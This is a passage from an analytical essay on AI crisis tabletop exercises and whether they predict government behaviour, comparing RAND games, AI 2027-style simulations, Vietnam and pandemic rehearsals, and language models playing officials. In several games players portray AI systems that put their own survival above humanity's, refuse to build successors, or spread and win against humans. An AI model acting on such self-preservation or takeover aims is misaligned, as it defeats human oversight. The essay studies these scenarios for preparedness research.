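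RAND also wrote both turns in advance, so a group that isolates every suspect data centre in the first turn will still find a week later that the agents have spread around the world. The exercise can show how players justified a decision, but not whether it would have worked.

RAND's questions partly shaped some of the findings. Players were invited to consider who was responsible, so it isn't surprising that every group discussed attribution. Notetakers looked for missing capabilities and plans, so they would have had little to record from a group that thought the government was well prepared. The published report is largely a list of these gaps. Players also wanted incompatible responses for different culprits, and this result is more informative because nothing in the instructions required it.

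Smith and colleagues mostly report what "participants" or "many participants" thought, without giving votes or counts. They don't say whether a second team of analysts, given the same notes, would have picked out the same issues. They also made small changes to the scenario between the four runs to sharpen the discussion. The evidence from Intelligence Rising is weaker still, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues relied on what facilitators remembered.

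Even if all four groups did the same thing, a third of all such groups might behave differently. If only two-thirds of groups would do it, the chance that four groups chosen at random would all do it is (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. For 26 groups playing the same scenario, the chance would be about one in 38,000. More runs can reduce the effect of luck in this way, but they don't correct the bias from recruiting people who are interested in AI.

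The funders of the research behind *Robot Insurgency* included Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Longview, who have all supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI states that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations, and nothing in the published reports contradicts this. An outlook shared by funders and researchers is more likely to affect which crises get rehearsed. Smith and colleagues say they chose to emphasise loss of control because people often describe the potential danger as very large, although its form is unclear.

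That is a sensible reason to rehearse something, but a minister can't learn how probable an AI crisis is from a programme made up of AI crises, and players who meet a rogue agent in every second turn may come to expect one. A useful check would be to run the same first turn with a different ending, in which a criminal gang or a faulty software update caused the incident, and count how many groups had already committed to the wrong explanation.

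### A game with a president in it

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, runs exercises in which someone plays the president. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. The group doesn't appear to have published after-action reports like RAND's, so most of what is known about how the games go comes from people who played them.

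In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes a tabletop game with a dozen players. One played the US president, another the White House chief of staff, and one man represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, during which AI improved at the speed forecast in *AI 2027*. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The result was an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

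The dice are useful because the other players can't assume that the organisers have made the AI dangerous. But a person still has to decide what the AI does, and Adler notes that his plans were probably less effective than a superintelligent system's would be. Players in other games have been more inventive. In one, the AIs, none of which shared human goals, refused to build more powerful successors because they doubted they could control them.

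Accounts of two other games show how much the outcome depends on the leaders the organisers start with. In the first, the US government was more competent and much more alarmed about AI than the player describing the game expected the real government to be. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government was the alarmed and competent one, and the other players behaved roughly as expected. China had too little to offer the United States, which was in the lead and unwilling to stop, and the AIs won.

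These results are interesting as arguments about bargaining power, but they are not evidence that an American president would be alarmed, because the organisers assumed that. Each ending also comes from a single game, and a bolder Chinese player might have changed the second ending.

### Finding gaps

RAND's Girven answers much of this criticism by writing that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness", meaning working out what decisions, capabilities and plans a government might need. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether a player resembles the secretary of state. If twelve well-informed people want to disconnect the most vulnerable power stations and discover that nobody has a list of them, that gap exists no matter who was playing, and officials can confirm it with a few phone calls.

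Exercises can help identify gaps in preparedness even if they don't predict what real leaders would do. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. The participants' highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. A government could judge that proposal on its merits, whether or not the players behaved as real leaders would.

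But choosing which gaps to fill still requires some prediction of what leaders would do. A private channel to Beijing is valuable only if a president would use it and China would answer. An expensive switch for shutting down robots is a waste of money if no leader would be willing to use it. Girven also sees a use for the exercises beyond preparedness, calling them a growing "empirical base" for understanding how people reason about AI policy. Who the players are matters a great deal for that purpose.

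A result repeated across exercises may seem better confirmed than it is. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China exploits American anger about AI. Players again struggled to attribute the attacks in time. That makes the difficulty more believable, but RAND designed both scenarios to be hard to attribute. The trouble investigators had identifying whose agents attacked Hugging Face is better confirmation, because nobody designed that incident to test attribution.

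### SIGMA II-64 and the Vietnam War

Older exercises offer a better test, because the events in their scenarios later happened. In September 1964, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff held a war game called SIGMA II-64 to explore what would happen if the United States bombed North Vietnam. Several players held relevant government posts, including McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force.

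In the game, bombing did not stop North Vietnam from supporting the war in the South, and the American side kept escalating and eventually sent ground troops. In the actual war, Johnson began sustained bombing in March 1965, and the first American combat units landed the same month. By the end of 1968 the United States had more than 500,000 troops in South Vietnam, and North Vietnam was still fighting.

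The events in SIGMA II-64 matched the enemy's later response and, roughly, the Americans' own. The players reacted to failure by escalating, as Johnson's government later did. This is the best argument for putting real office-holders into exercises, since the players were among those who would advise on the real decision.

The game didn't change that decision. George Ball, the under secretary of state, cited it in a long memo in October 1964 that questioned the case for escalation. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara disliked the memo, and Johnson apparently didn't read it until early 1965. In February, Bundy himself recommended sustained bombing. He put its chance of success between 25% and 75%, and argued that it would be worthwhile even if it failed, partly because it would answer the charge that the government hadn't done everything it could.

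Bundy advised bombing even though he knew how the game had gone, and he had a reason to bomb that didn't depend on the bombing working. A war game can show players that a policy will probably fail, but it doesn't expose them to blame for not trying it. After an AI exercise, a minister might likewise order a broad network shutdown despite having learned that it wouldn't stop an agent, because doing nothing would look worse.

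One accurate game is also limited evidence that games in general predict well. The Pentagon ran many other games in the 1960s, and historians have had less reason to write about the ones that got the future wrong. To find out how well such games predict, someone would need to gather all of them, write down what each implied before checking what happened, and count how many were wrong.

### Exercise Cygnus and Covid-19

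The British government rehearsed a pandemic in Exercise Cygnus a little over three years before it had to manage a real one. The three-day exercise in October 2016 involved more than 900 people from government departments, the health service and local emergency bodies. Ministers took part in simulated COBR meetings. The scenario was an influenza pandemic in its seventh week, with the virus already widespread.

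The official report on Cygnus concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not enough for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. It raised particular doubts about whether social care could cope if hospitals discharged large numbers of patients. In spring 2020 hospitals did discharge patients into care homes, which suffered some of the worst outbreaks in the country.

But Cygnus didn't cover the decisions that dominated 2020. Since the imagined virus had already spread everywhere, nobody practised stopping it through a national lockdown or mass testing. The Covid-19 inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Alice, a much smaller exercise earlier in 2016, simulated an outbreak of the coronavirus MERS and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but it received far less attention.

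Officials drafted an emergency bill after Cygnus, and parts of it went into the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. But by June 2020 the government had fully dealt with only eight of the 22 lessons from the exercise. The board responsible for the work did not meet for about a year from November 2018, while officials prepared for a possible exit from the European Union without a deal. The public could not read the Cygnus report until 2020, so voters could not ask why the work had stopped.

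Cygnus was a more reliable guide to the state of the health and care system than to the choices ministers would face. This supports Girven's argument that exercises are useful for finding gaps, though the gaps people find depend on the disaster they imagine. A government that rehearsed only attacks on power grids might still have no plan for an AI agent that quietly alters bank records. Finding a gap also doesn't help if the officials who should fill it are moved to another emergency.

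### Replacing the players with language models

Ministers are hard to gather for an afternoon, but a language model can play through the same crisis thousands of times. If models behaved as leaders do, researchers could easily test many variations of a scenario. Lamparth and colleagues examined how closely models match leaders' behavior by giving the same game to people and to three OpenAI models.

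The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams. They acted as US officials advising the president in 2026, as Chinese militia boats crowded an American carrier group near Taiwan. In the first move, they set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, after the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese crew members, they responded to a China that was either escalating or trying to keep things as they were. The two moves offered 21 actions in total. For the machine version, a single model wrote a whole team's discussion and then its choices, with 80 simulated games for each set-up.

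| Players | Actions with no significant difference from human teams | Aggressive in move two after an aggressive move one | Aggressive in move two after a restrained move one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 100% | 86% |

The newer models matched people on fewer actions than the oldest one did, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily imitate people better. The matches are also limited evidence of similarity, because a comparison with 48 human teams can fail to detect a real difference.

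Seemingly minor changes to the set-up affected the results. When the instructions included the president's priorities, which began with protecting American lives and ended with avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. Asking for a longer imaginary discussion generally made the choices more aggressive.

Lamparth and colleagues say the simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony". The officials made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to argue. When the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist in one test and an aggressive sociopath in another, the choices did not differ significantly. This is a serious problem for simulating a particular president, because a method that misses the difference between a pacifist and a sociopath is unlikely to capture the difference between Carter and Reagan.

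Human teams that began aggressively almost always continued that way, so a cabinet's first response to an AI incident may be hard to soften later. The experts responded to what China was doing, but being told that the AI weapon was more accurate or its crew better trained had no detectable effect on their choices. Ministers in an AI incident might likewise pay more attention to a rival's behaviour than to a technical briefing, although 48 teams are too few to rule out a modest effect of the technical information.

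All three models are now old. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) reports on newer ones, including GPT-5.2, in simulated nuclear crises. They could model an opponent's thinking and often escalated, but the scenarios were extreme, and one side frequently faced annihilation. The AI system in the Taiwan Strait game was more cautious than the human players. Because the results vary this much between models and scenarios, they don't yet show how any government would behave.

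Models may be more useful as opponents. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic war game in which an off-the-shelf AI system played Russia's leadership against human players from NATO countries. The designers gave the system weights for Russia's strategic priorities, institutions and limits on escalation, and it made new decisions each turn. It could surprise the players in ways a script can't, but its portrayal of Russia's leadership could only be as accurate as those weights.

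Such a simulation is hard to check against history, because a model asked what Kennedy would do about missiles in Cuba has probably been trained on accounts of what he did. A fairer test would be to record a model's predictions about a sitting government's next few decisions, ask experienced officials for theirs, and compare both with what the government does.
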